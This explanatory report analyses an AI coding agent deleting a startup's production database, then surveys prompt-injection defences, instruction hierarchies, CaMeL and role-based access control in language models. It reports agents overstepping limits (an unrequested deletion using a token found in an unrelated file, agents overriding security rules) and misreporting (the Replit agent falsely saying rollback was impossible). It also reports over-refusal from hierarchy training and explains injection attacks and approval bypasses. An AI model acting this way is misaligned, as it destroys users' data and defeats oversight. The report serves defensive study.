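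The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes this sequence:

1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it met a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details did not match what the system expected.
2. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
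3. It looked for an API token, which is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password, and found one in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent one deletion request, with the token and the volume's ID, to Railway's API, the interface through which programs control a customer's account.
5. Railway's API accepted the token and deleted the volume immediately. The volume held the production database, and the backups disappeared with it.

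The deletion took nine seconds and almost certainly happened on April 24, the date in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* dates it to April 25, but Crane was writing on a Saturday about the previous afternoon, and April 24 was a Friday.

Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, and Cooper replied that such a deletion should not be possible. Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data more than 30 hours later. By then it was the weekend, and people were arriving to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of his newest customers were missing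 from the restored database, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

### What the token was for and how much data came back

Crane says that PocketOS created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses at which its services appear. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the token had access to everything in the account. The two statements are compatible because Crane describes the token's purpose and Abdelwahab describes its powers. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, wrongly calls it an AWS key. Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce the request, which went to Railway's API, and Abdelwahab confirms that it was a Railway token.

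Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have made a safer token. Crane writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, which restrict a program to one workspace, project or environment. He concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the choice obvious, and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access.

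Crane was therefore wrong that all tokens had the same reach, but a narrower one might not have prevented the deletion. The narrower tokens limit where a program can act, and Abdelwahab does not say that they limit what it can do there. Only OAuth, a separate method meant for third-party apps, comes with what he calls granular permissions. The custom domains of a live service presumably belong to its production environment, so a token restricted to that environment would have been enough to manage them. That token could probably still have deleted the production volume.

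Reports on how much data was recovered also conflict, mostly because they describe different days. Techzine says PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months, which matches Crane's first post. But Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes an April 27 message in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is back "with all their data". Clauday's *Cursor + Opus 4.6 wiped a production database in 9 seconds* puts the final loss at 46 minutes of data but gives no source for the figure. PocketOS probably recovered all or nearly all of its data.

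The recovery was a surprise because Crane had quoted a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" in case a data centre fails, whether or not the customer has set up any. He adds that the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable. He does not specify which copy Railway restored, but in either case the data survived the weekend, and Crane had no way of knowing that.

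### The agent's confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and the reply soon became famous as a "confession". In it, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the environments shared the volume, had not read Railway's documentation, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats the reply as an admission made "on the record, in writing".

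The agent's apology is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model generates an explanation as it does any other answer, by continuing the text in its context window. By then, the window would have contained the project's rules, the commands the agent had run, and a question from a user whose database was gone. An apology that compared the agent's commands with the rules was a likely continuation, whatever calculation had led to the deletion.

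The wording of the rules supports this doubt. The rule that the reply quotes most fully forbids destructive *git* commands unless the user requests them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code, so the rule as worded did not cover deleting a Railway volume. Deleting a volume is far worse than anything the rule mentions, as argued in the reply, but a careful diagnosis might have included this gap, because the developer could close it.

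An earlier case shows that such statements can be false. In July 2025 an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who was testing the platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives, that Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, and that the agent later said it had panicked. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recounts that he tried anyway and recovered his data.

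Futurism cautioned early on that Crane's story relied heavily on the AI's explanation of its own actions. The session log is better evidence, because it recorded the commands before anyone asked for an explanation. Crane later went through the log on screen in an interview for ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*. A log can confirm some of the AI's explanation, such as whether the agent opened Railway's documentation, but it can confirm that the agent "guessed" only if the model wrote something to that effect before it acted.

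### Functionality, permissions and autonomy

The uncertainty about the agent's reasoning matters less than it may seem. OWASP defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that lets a model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model malfunction. It divides the root cause into three parts:

- **Excessive functionality:** the agent has tools, or functions within a tool, that its task does not need.
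- **Excessive permissions:** the tools have rights on other systems that the task does not need.
- **Excessive autonomy:** the agent can take high-impact actions without any independent check or approval.

The agent's excess functionality was its ability to run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. OWASP advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where they can, because a shell that can write a file can also do almost anything else. But a coding agent needs to run tests and install software, and most programmers would find it much less useful without a shell. Restricting the internet addresses the shell can contact would be more realistic than removing it, and a rule that blocked Railway's API during staging work would have stopped the request.

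The excess permissions came from two separate mistakes with the token. It could do far more than manage domains, and the agent could read it while working on a task unrelated to domains. A narrower token would also protect the company from a thief or a careless script. Keeping tokens out of files the agent can open would protect the company from this agent even if every token were too powerful.

The deletion itself shows excessive autonomy. Cursor could have required a person's approval before running the command, and Railway's API could have required confirmation before carrying it out, but neither did.

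Two factors in the incident do not belong under any of these headings. The credential mismatch was only the trigger, and a badly worded request could have had the same effect. Storing the backups with the original data made the damage worse, but it would have been just as unwise in a company that used no AI.

Crane calls the task only "routine", so the middle column of this table is partly an estimate.

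| | What the staging task needed | What the agent had |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Code and settings for the task | Also an unrelated file containing a token |
| Commands | Those that build and test the software | A shell that could send requests to Railway's API |
| Reach within Railway | The staging environment at most | Every project and workspace in the account |
| Actions within Railway | Probably no deletions | Deleting any volume |
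| Approval | A person's consent to anything irreversible | No check that stopped the deletion |

### Which control would have been enough

Crane and Railway between them propose four main controls: a scoped token, a confirmation step, delayed deletion and separate backups. Some would have stopped the deletion, and others would have saved the data despite it.

A **scoped token** that could only change domains would have prevented the deletion. Railway's API would have rejected the request, and the rental firms could have operated normally that Saturday. Crane wants customers to be able to limit tokens by operation, environment and resource, and the limit on operations matters most here. A scoped token would no longer protect the database if the agent found a more powerful token in another file.

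**Confirmation** is a stronger safeguard when the agent can't give it itself. Crane's suggestions include typing the volume's name and approving the deletion by text message or email. An agent can type a name as easily as a person can, although looking it up might have put the word "production" into its context window. A message to Crane's phone would have been a much better barrier, if he read it before answering.

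With **delayed deletion**, the host hides the volume at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made in its dashboard, the web page where people manage their accounts, but deletions through the API had no delay. Railway extended the 48 hours to the API after the incident, as its *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes. Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes, so he would have had nearly two days to reverse the deletion. This control would have saved the data by itself, regardless of the token's power or the model's judgement, though there would still have been a short outage.

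Delayed deletion of volumes does not protect everything an agent can destroy. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the Railway customer docrocket-mad describes losing bookings and financial records to a command that ran inside the database. The customer had read about PocketOS and asked for the same recovery. According to the reply marked as the solution, the volume was still intact, and Railway cannot reverse individual database commands without a backup. An agent that found a database password instead of a Railway token could do this kind of damage.

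**Separate backups** would have saved whatever data existed at the time of the last copy. The most frequent schedule in Railway's *Backups* is daily, so a daily copy stored elsewhere would have limited the loss to about a day's bookings. If Railway did restore PocketOS from its off-site copies, separate backups did eventually recover the data. But Crane announced the recovery only on the third day, too late to help the firms with customers waiting at the counter. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* now warns that "a backup you have never restored is unverified". The guide also covers continuous archiving to separate storage, which can return a database to the moment before a bad command and would help in a case like docrocket-mad's.

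Either a domain-only token or delayed deletion would therefore have prevented the loss on its own, and the token would also have prevented the outage. If a company can have only one, delayed deletion is probably the better choice, because it works even if nobody has predicted which credentials an agent will find.

### Human approval and its limits

OWASP recommends that a person approve high-impact actions before an agent takes them. Almost anyone asked whether to delete PocketOS's production database would have said no, but in practice it is difficult to ensure that the question reaches someone who is paying attention.

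A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a day, nearly all of them harmless. If it asks for approval each time, the user learns that the answer is almost always yes and starts to approve requests without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. If one request in 300 is dangerous and a tired user reads one in ten, the user has about a 10% chance of catching the dangerous one, and extra prompts will probably lower that chance. A reader commenting on the Tom's Hardware article complained of programmers who skip review altogether by setting their agents to confirm everything automatically, though this is only an anecdote.

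Requesting approval only for high-impact actions reduces approval fatigue, but some part of the system then has to recognise those actions. In the shell, the deletion was a web request in the same format as many harmless ones, but Railway's API received it as a call to a function named `volumeDelete`. The API is therefore a much better place to request approval, and OWASP says the approval step can be in the downstream system.

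The person approving also needs the right information. The agent's request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. If Cursor had shown Crane that string and he knew the agent was working in staging, he might well have approved it. A useful prompt would come from ordinary code that looks up the volume and displays its name, environment and the service using it, because a description written by the model could repeat the model's mistake.

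Even a well-designed approval step fails if the model can switch it off. AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, describes such a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for agent developers. One tool asks the operator for approval before running Python code on the computer that hosts the agent. It also had a setting, intended for use when no operator is present, that skipped the approval request. Another tool in the package bundles several tool calls into one, and it passed that setting along if the model included it. A malicious prompt could therefore get the model to run an attacker's code without asking for approval.

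The flaw affected only agents that had both tools, so removing either one was a temporary fix. In version 0.8.5, released in August 2026, AWS made the code-running tool read the setting only from the operator's configuration, which a tool call cannot change. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* rates the flaw's severity at 9.2 out of 10 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. It listed no known exploitation on August 25, the day of publication, when attackers had had little time to use the flaw.

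Other tools had the same fault. Three weeks earlier, AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) had disclosed that the package's shell tool also let the model control whether the tool asked the operator for approval. Callahan (2026), in *AWS Strands Agents Tools Received Four CVEs in 23 Days*, traces four flaws from July and August to a single cause: the package let the model fill in security settings such as approval and credentials. In October GCVE recorded a similar weakness in MoviePilot, an open-source program whose agent reads web pages and torrent listings. The model could override the safety check in MoviePilot's command tool by marking a dangerous command as confirmed.

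GCVE classifies these flaws under MITRE's prompt-injection weakness, and an attacker would use an injection to exploit them. But AWS fixed them by taking the approval setting out of the model's control, which is a remedy for excessive autonomy, and did not change how the model interprets text. An agent could also have skipped the approval step by accident, if the model had included the setting in an ordinary call.

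### The dispute over fault

Crane blames Railway most and Cursor second. He says Railway didn't ask for confirmation before deletions, didn't offer tokens limited to particular operations, and provided backups that a customer could lose along with the original data. He also points out that, the day before the incident, Railway was promoting a service for connecting AI agents to its platform.

Abdelwahab acknowledges that the API lacked a way to undo deletions and that the token process was confusing. He argues that the API treated the request as it would treat one from any deployment script, and that the agent had bypassed newer protections by using a "legacy endpoint". Customers' scripts do rely on an API that carries out valid requests without asking for confirmation. But Railway already gave people who deleted a volume in the dashboard 48 hours to change their minds. A script can also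 delete a volume by mistake, so the lack of a similar delay in the API was a defect even without AI agents.

PocketOS can be faulted for leaving a powerful, long-lived token in a file where an agent could find it, and for relying on one company for both its database and its recent backups. Legal commentary on Mondaq calls the incident a failure of governance and says that any villain is "not the AI". It wrongly describes the deletion request as unauthenticated, which makes Railway's API sound worse than it was. Still, three of the four failures it lists concern Railway's design, and the fourth is the lack of enforced approval in the Cursor installation. Crane responds to criticism over the token by saying that nothing in Railway's process warned him what it could do. That is a fair answer about the token but a weaker one about the backups, because Railway's documentation did include a warning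 about them, though it was hard to find.

Cursor's share of the blame is difficult to judge. Crane quotes Cursor documentation that advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also cites a bug, acknowledged by a Cursor employee in December 2025, in which an agent kept running commands after the user had told it not to run anything. Crane mentions written safety rules in his set-up, but he does not say which of Cursor's enforced approval settings were on. Cursor had a serious defect if those settings were on and failed, but its fault lies more in its defaults and marketing if they were off. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

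Crane postpones the question of the model's responsibility, but stresses that he was paying for Anthropic's flagship model, so nobody could tell him to use a better one. Abdelwahab dismisses the question, writing that a next-word predictor will do what next-word predictors do. That understates the developer's responsibility. Using a credential meant for another purpose to delete something one has not identified is bad practice, and training can make it rarer. Other developers' models can also go beyond a task's intended limits. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that OpenAI models under test reached outside systems in July 2026.

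Even if such deletions become rarer, a single one can lose a company its data. Security specialists who spoke to ITPro for *Nine seconds was all it took* mostly discussed access. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security called the incident an access-control failure, and Aaron Rose of Check Point said that each agent should have its own account with minimal rights. In July 2026 Antipov reported a similar incident with a newer model in the Russian-language article *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. Claude Opus 5 had reportedly mistaken a production database for a test one and destroyed it, and the developer could recover only part of the data from backups.

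## Identity inside the model: how a model judges whose instructions it is reading

The PocketOS deletion involved no text from outsiders. But many agents read email, web pages and files written by strangers, and if an agent follows instructions in that text, the stranger gains use of the agent's tools. Developers try to prevent this by training models to rank the sources of the text in the context window. This is identity and access control inside the model, which must distinguish a developer's instructions from a stranger's without a password or signature to check.

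### How chat formats mark the source of a message

The application's software inserts special tokens into the context window to mark where each message starts and to show its source by giving it a role, such as "user" or "tool". Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trace these tokens to a formatting trick. An early model that received the question "What is 1+1?" might continue with "What is 2+2?" instead of answering. Users got answers by typing "User:" before the question and "Assistant:" after it. Developers later replaced these typed labels with tokens that users can't control.

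*IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), lists four roles for incoming text, from highest rank to lowest. The last column shows which text in Dana's assistant would fall under each role if the assistant ran on an OpenAI model.

| Role | Who supplies the text | In Dana's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System | The company that provides the model | OpenAI's general rules |
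| Developer | The company that built the application | The rule against writing to external addresses |
| User | The person using the application | Dana's request |
| Tool | Whatever a tool call returns | The supplier's email |

Older formats have no developer role, so the developer's instructions go in the system message.

No code checks a role marker the way it checks Dana's password. The marker is a token in the context window, and training determines how much it raises or lowers the influence of the text that follows. According to *When Context Gets Root* (2026), some of this training is deliberate, and some is accidental because responses in the chat logs that models learn from nearly always follow the system prompt. The paper treats correct labelling as a security requirement. If an application puts the supplier's email under the developer's marker, the model will tend to give the email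 a developer's authority.

The markers also identify the channel a message came through, not the person who sent it. Dana and the finance director are both "user", so a model that should show them different files needs other information to tell them apart.

### OpenAI's instruction hierarchy

In 2024, models often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than a stranger's. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. They proposed training models to prioritize system messages over user messages, and user messages over tool results.

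A lower-ranking instruction can be legitimate. If the system message sets up a chatbot to sell cars, a customer may reasonably ask it to speak Spanish, but shouldn't be able to make it sell a car for a dollar. Wallace and colleagues wanted the model to follow lower-ranking instructions that fit the higher-ranking ones and to ignore the rest, or to refuse if it could not otherwise proceed.

In the 2024 paper "The Instruction Hierarchy", OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on two kinds of synthetic example. For legitimate instructions, they split a request, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish", into pieces, put the pieces in messages with different roles, and trained the model to answer as it would have answered the whole request. For illegitimate instructions, they added a conflicting message and trained the model to answer as though that message were absent. They also trained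 a second model to plant instructions in search results, rewarding it when it misled the first model.

The paper simplifies the case of web pages by assuming that the model should ignore every instruction it finds there. Some of these instructions are legitimate by the paper's own definition, such as a link that tells readers to click for a basketball score. But it is hard to think of many tasks that need a model to obey a web page, so the simplification was probably a good tradeoff.

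Wallace and colleagues compared the trained model with one trained the same way but without the hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63%, including against attempts to extract the system message. It improved by up to 34% against kinds of attack they had left out of the training, such as jailbreaks and instructions in the results of tools other than the browser. Only describing the hierarchy in a system message worked much less well. But the trained model refused more harmless requests that resembled attacks, such as innocent questions about its instructions. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still succeed, but their tests couldn't show how often because nobody adapted the attacks to the new model.

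### Newer training sets

Guo and colleagues write the ranking as a formula. Let $\mathcal{B}_0$ be every possible response, and let $\mathcal{C}_i$ be the responses that the instructions of role $i$ allow, starting with the system role and working down:

$$\mathcal{B}_i = \begin{cases} \mathcal{B}_{i-1} \cap \mathcal{C}_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ \mathcal{B}_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

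Suppose the developer requires English, Dana asks for two sentences, and a retrieved file contains an instruction to respond in French. The developer's rule limits the model to English responses, and Dana's request limits it further to those with two sentences. None of these is in French, so the file's instruction has no effect.

Read literally, the formula allows any request that doesn't conflict with what Dana or the developer has said. If neither has mentioned links, it allows a request in the file for a link to the supplier's website. It would also allow a hidden request to send the price list, unless someone had thought to forbid that. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by counting unrelated instructions as illegitimate too. A ranking of sources only settles conflicts, so an agent also needs a rule that nothing in a tool result counts as an order.

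To train GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, Guo and colleagues built exercises that each contain a fixed high-ranking instruction, an empty slot for a lower-ranking message and a short Python program that grades the response. The instructions are simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so that failures come from the conflict between instructions rather than the difficulty of the task. An attacking model fills the slot, tries its message on the model in training and revises it, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. Some exercises penalise needless refusal. The trained model scored 77% for helpfulness in safety-related conversations, compared with 61% when trained without these exercises.

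| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 tests | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public test that includes injections | 88% | 91% |
| Conflicts between system and developer messages | 86% | 86% |
| Tasks on which human attackers succeeded | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| Chats in which its answer beat that of o1, an older model | 71% | 66% |

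The row on human attackers is the most informative because they could adapt. Guo and colleagues hired 127 workers and usually offered a shared bounty of $510 for breaking each kind of task. The workers made about 52 attempts per task against the trained model, up from 33, but succeeded less often. A second check, in which the model reviewed its own answers for violations, cut their success to 7.1% of tasks.

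The perfect score on the internal injection test deserves less weight because the attacks were fixed in advance. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the finished GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate started low but climbed steadily.

Training sets can also leave out whole kinds of conflict. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) divide a task into its goal and the constraints on it. They found that the training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA contain no conflicts between two goals. In one of their examples, the system message tells the model to wrap the user's message in tags, while the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response wraps the user's message in tags without obeying it. Similarly, an email assistant has to process an email that contains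 a command without obeying the command.

Chen and colleagues trained two small open models on 9,544 such pairs. Performance under conflict, as a share of performance without conflict, rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma4-12B-it. Average scores on ordinary tasks changed by less than two points. The team didn't test attacks designed against the trained models, so these gains are less certain than OpenAI's.

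Other researchers want hierarchies with more levels. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes one with five and notes that earlier published methods stop at three or four. More levels would let an application distinguish, for example, a colleague's file from a stranger's web page, but each extra level adds pairs of sources that a model can confuse.

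### How current models score

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations on 2,323 instruction conflicts, running each five times. In some, a user's request conflicts with the system message. In the others, the user makes an ordinary request and a tool returns text containing an unrelated instruction. On average, the models followed the system message over the user's request in 84.6% of cases, but resisted instructions in tool results in only 69.6%.

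A model that does well against users may still do badly against tool results. Grok 4.20 scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tool results. Qwen 3 235B-A22B resisted 5.4% of the instructions in tool results, so an agent built on it would follow almost any instruction a stranger placed there. Adding a detailed warning about injections to the system message raised the average score against tool results from 63.4% to 76.2%, but made almost no difference for Qwen.

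Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% on tool results, but it also deleted PocketOS's database. A model that ranks its sources perfectly can still do great damage without any instruction to do so.

### Markers against wording

These scores measure how often models obey the wrong source, but they don't explain why. Ye and colleagues argue that the cause is role confusion, their term for when a model internally represents text that sounds like a user's message in almost the same way as text that carries the user's marker. Another possibility is that the model registers the text as a tool result and follows it anyway.

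To test this, they built a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations and estimates which role the model has assigned to each token. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles (system, user, tool, the assistant's answer and the model's private reasoning). Because the passages were the same, the probe could learn only from differences the markers caused in the activations.

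They then ran the probe on a conversation about gardening. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct markers, 83% with no markers, and 85% with markers that labelled everything as user text, so the wording alone was enough to produce a high score. In a larger test on four models, Ye and colleagues marked real users' messages as tool results. The probe still gave them a 76–88% probability of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool text.

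The confusion also predicts whether attacks succeed. Ye and colleagues planted one malicious request in web pages, varied the text around it, and had an agent summarise the pages 1,000 times. The attack succeeded in 2% of cases where the model registered the request least strongly as user text, and in 70% of cases where it did so most strongly. In a separate experiment, attacks using text that imitated a model's reasoning succeeded 61% of the time. When the researchers rewrote that text in a different style but kept the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

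Ye and colleagues conclude that models resist injections mostly by recognising familiar attacks, and McCauley and colleagues' results offer some support. The average model resisted 80.3% of instructions in tool results to disclose information, but only 49.8% of those that merely changed the format of the answer, such as its language. This gap is consistent with models having learned what attacks look like, because a model that judged instructions by their source would ignore both kinds equally.

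Claude Opus 4.6 is the exception, with 100% in both categories, so the conclusion may not hold for every model. Ye and colleagues probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. Probing the same model before and after hierarchy training would show whether the training changes how the model represents sources or only teaches it to recognise more attacks.

### A retrieved document that reads like a developer's message

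Suppose Dana asks the office assistant what the company paid for paper last year. The file search returns an invoice and also a draft that a colleague in marketing saved in a shared folder. The draft contains standing instructions for a different program, the company's customer-service chatbot, and tells "the assistant" never to discuss prices and to refer such questions to the sales team. Nobody is attacking Dana. The model's input now includes these four pieces of text:

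| Text | Marker | What the wording resembles |
|---|---|---|
| The office assistant's own instructions | Developer | A developer's message |
| Dana's question | User | A user's message |
| The invoice | Tool | A business document |
| The draft for the customer chatbot | Tool | A developer's message |

The right answer is on the invoice, and the draft is irrelevant. But the assistant may tell Dana to ask the sales team, because the draft's label and wording point to different sources. Although the application labelled the draft correctly, the model can't store that label separately from the wording's influence. The label and the wording both contribute to the same internal estimate of where the text came from.

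Ye and colleagues didn't test this exact combination, but they found that position matters more than the marker for system messages. The later text appears, the less strongly the model reads it as a system message. A draft that arrives after Dana's question may therefore never gain a developer's full authority, but a user's authority would be enough to put it on equal terms with Dana.

Some applications make matters worse by pasting retrieved text straight into the user's message, so the marker is wrong as well as the wording. Wallace and colleagues advise developers of a summarising tool to put the task in the system message and the outside text in the user message. That works when the user message contains only material to summarise. In Dana's assistant, putting the draft in the user message would give it the same authority as her own instructions.

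The harm here is a wasted call to the sales team. A supplier could deliberately write a similar document that asks for something worse, with the same mismatch between marker and wording.

### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he sees a good chance that prompt injection will never have a proper fix. He treats it as a risk that remains after every precaution, and suggests that a system that can't tolerate that risk may be a poor use for a language model. He is wary of filters that block known phrases, since an attacker can reword a command endlessly.

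Xu and colleagues call the underlying failure "instruction boundary collapse". The theorem by Pant and colleagues supports David C to the extent that it rules out a guarantee inside the model's shared calculation.

The case for training is that a low failure rate is valuable even without a guarantee. Wallace and colleagues compare safeguards for agents to internet safeguards such as spam filters, which people rely on even though they sometimes fail. In OpenAI's test with human attackers, training reduced the attackers' success rate per attempt from 1.5% to 0.4%.

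The comparison with spam is weaker than it looks, because a spam message that gets through wastes a few seconds, while a successful injection could make the model send out the price list. Attackers can also retry. If the rate in OpenAI's test applied to hidden requests in email, a supplier who sent 250 different ones could expect about one success. The real rate for email might be much lower or higher, because OpenAI's workers were attacking simple rules in a test and could see how the model replied.

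A perfect score doesn't rule out failures either. McCauley and colleagues ran 1,824 conflicts involving tool results five times each, or 9,120 trials. By a common rule of thumb, zero failures in *n* independent trials is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/*n*, which here is about one in 3,000. The true limit is higher because many of the scenarios come from the same templates, so the trials aren't fully independent. An attacker may also try something that no template includes.

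David C's position seems right about present models. Training has made injections rarer, but nobody has shown that it can make them impossible. Even with a vulnerable model, an application could be safe from many injections if the model's mistakes could not reach its tools.

### CaMeL and the source of data

David C recommends safeguards outside the model that don't depend on its judgement, and cites CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich. CaMeL develops Willison's earlier idea of splitting the work between two models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works.

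A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text, and writes a short program. When Dana asks for the latest quote and wants the total sent to Omar, the program might be:

```
email = read_mail(sender="paper supplier", latest=True)
total = quarantined_model("Find the total in this quote.", email)
send_message("omar@ourcompany.example", total)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, then runs the program line by line. The quarantined model reads the supplier's email but has no tools. If the email contains a hidden request for the price list, this model may well follow it, but the worst it can do is return the wrong text as `total`. The program has no line that opens the price list, and the email cannot add one.

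The interpreter also records that `total` came from the supplier's email. Before each tool call, it can check such records against a policy, such as one that stops private data from going to anyone who isn't allowed to read it. Because the interpreter tracks where each value came from, the privileged model never has to judge whether a sentence sounds like Dana.

CaMeL gives Dana authority over the plan and gives the supplier's text none, so Dana's request still works. It would not work under the privilege-lowering rule that David C relays. The rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents", according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

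This design still can't tell whether the supplier's total is honest. It also completes fewer tasks, because the privileged model must write the program before anyone has read the data. If Dana asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier's email requests, there is no safe program to write, because the email can only select between steps already in the program. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, Peters-Gill and colleagues call the loss comparatively modest, and *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes task performance as comparable. Even if the average loss is modest, it may be large for a company whose staff mostly want an assistant to act on incoming mail.

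Developers also have to write CaMeL's policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that CaMeL writes its programs in a restricted form of Python that is hard to analyse in advance, and proposes a purpose-built language with simpler loops and conditions.

### Losing track of the source between agents

CaMeL's protection can also disappear when one agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for information on the applicants, summarised the result and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The first two agents handled the planted instruction as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its written request, and the notification agent accepted the whole request as its user's instructions.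 It then emailed the applicants' details to an outside address as well.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. It happens because outside text ends up under a label that carries authority, as when a retrieved file is pasted into Dana's message. Agents have made similar mistakes outside planned tests of prompt injection. Chen and colleagues report that OpenAI agents under evaluation compromised parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that some had taken messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

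As a remedy, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents one channel for instructions and another for outside data. In their benchmark, injections succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The small drop from 0.2% to zero matters because an attacker who knows about the gap between separate CaMeLs can target it, as their own demonstration did. Agents complete fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, though the loss tends to shrink with more capable models and is modest for the strongest ones they tested.

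## Access control inside the model: language models trained to enforce user roles

CaMeL stops a stranger's text from directing an agent's tools. A company also has information that only some employees may see. Suppose Dana's company wants its assistant to answer salary questions from payroll staff. Dana has no right to know what Omar earns, so if she and a payroll clerk ask the same question about his salary, the assistant should tell only the clerk.

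The company could train a separate model for each department, but each would learn from much less data. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on one department's emails, which may be too few for it to learn to write good emails for the organisation. In the paper's experiments, separate models were substantially less useful than one trained on all the data. Companies therefore have a reason to share one model among people with different permissions.

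Ordinary software often uses role-based access control, which RAND's *Access Controls* defines as assigning permissions according to people's roles in the organisation. With a language model, developers can limit access in three places.

| Where the limit sits | How it would keep Omar's salary from Dana |
|---|---|
| Training data | The company trains the model Dana uses without any payroll records. |
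| Prompt | The application states Dana's role in the context window, and the model decides whether to answer. |
| Retrieval | The application searches only files Dana may open, so the salary never reaches the model. |

The prompt is the easiest place to put access rules, since they take only a sentence or two. But enforcement then depends on the model, so several research teams have tried to train models to enforce such rules more reliably.

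### Three ways to train for roles

*Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues, 2025) uses two invented organisations with 20 roles each. In one, a chief executive supervises everyone directly. The other has four department managers between the chief executive and the remaining staff. Senior roles inherit the permissions of the roles below them.

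The team built one dataset from Dolly, a public collection of about 15,000 instructions and answers, by grouping instructions with similar meanings and assigning the groups to roles. For the other, GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions and answers to suit each role. Each training set had 6,000 examples that paired a request with a role, and roughly half were allowed. The team compared three methods:

- **A BERT classifier.** BERT is an older type of language model that labels text instead of writing it. It reads the request and the role, and returns "allow" or "deny".
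- **An LLM classifier.** This is a small chat model, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that the team fine-tuned (trained further) to return only "true" or "false".
- **Role-conditioned generation.** The same chat models learn to write either the full answer or a refusal.

The ranges below cover six models per method and both datasets.

| Method | Accuracy | Forbidden requests granted | Allowed requests refused |
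|---|---|---|---|
| BERT classifier | 65–90% | 18–77% | 4–7% |
| LLM classifier | 82–89% | 20–34% | 2–12% |
| Role-conditioned generation | 73–85% | 24–50% | 5–23% |

ModernBERT Large, a BERT classifier, had the best accuracy at 90.0%, although Almheiri and colleagues credit that result to the LLM classifiers in their discussion. The LLM classifiers were more consistent from model to model. Even the best system granted nearly a fifth of the forbidden requests, far more than a company would accept from a file server.

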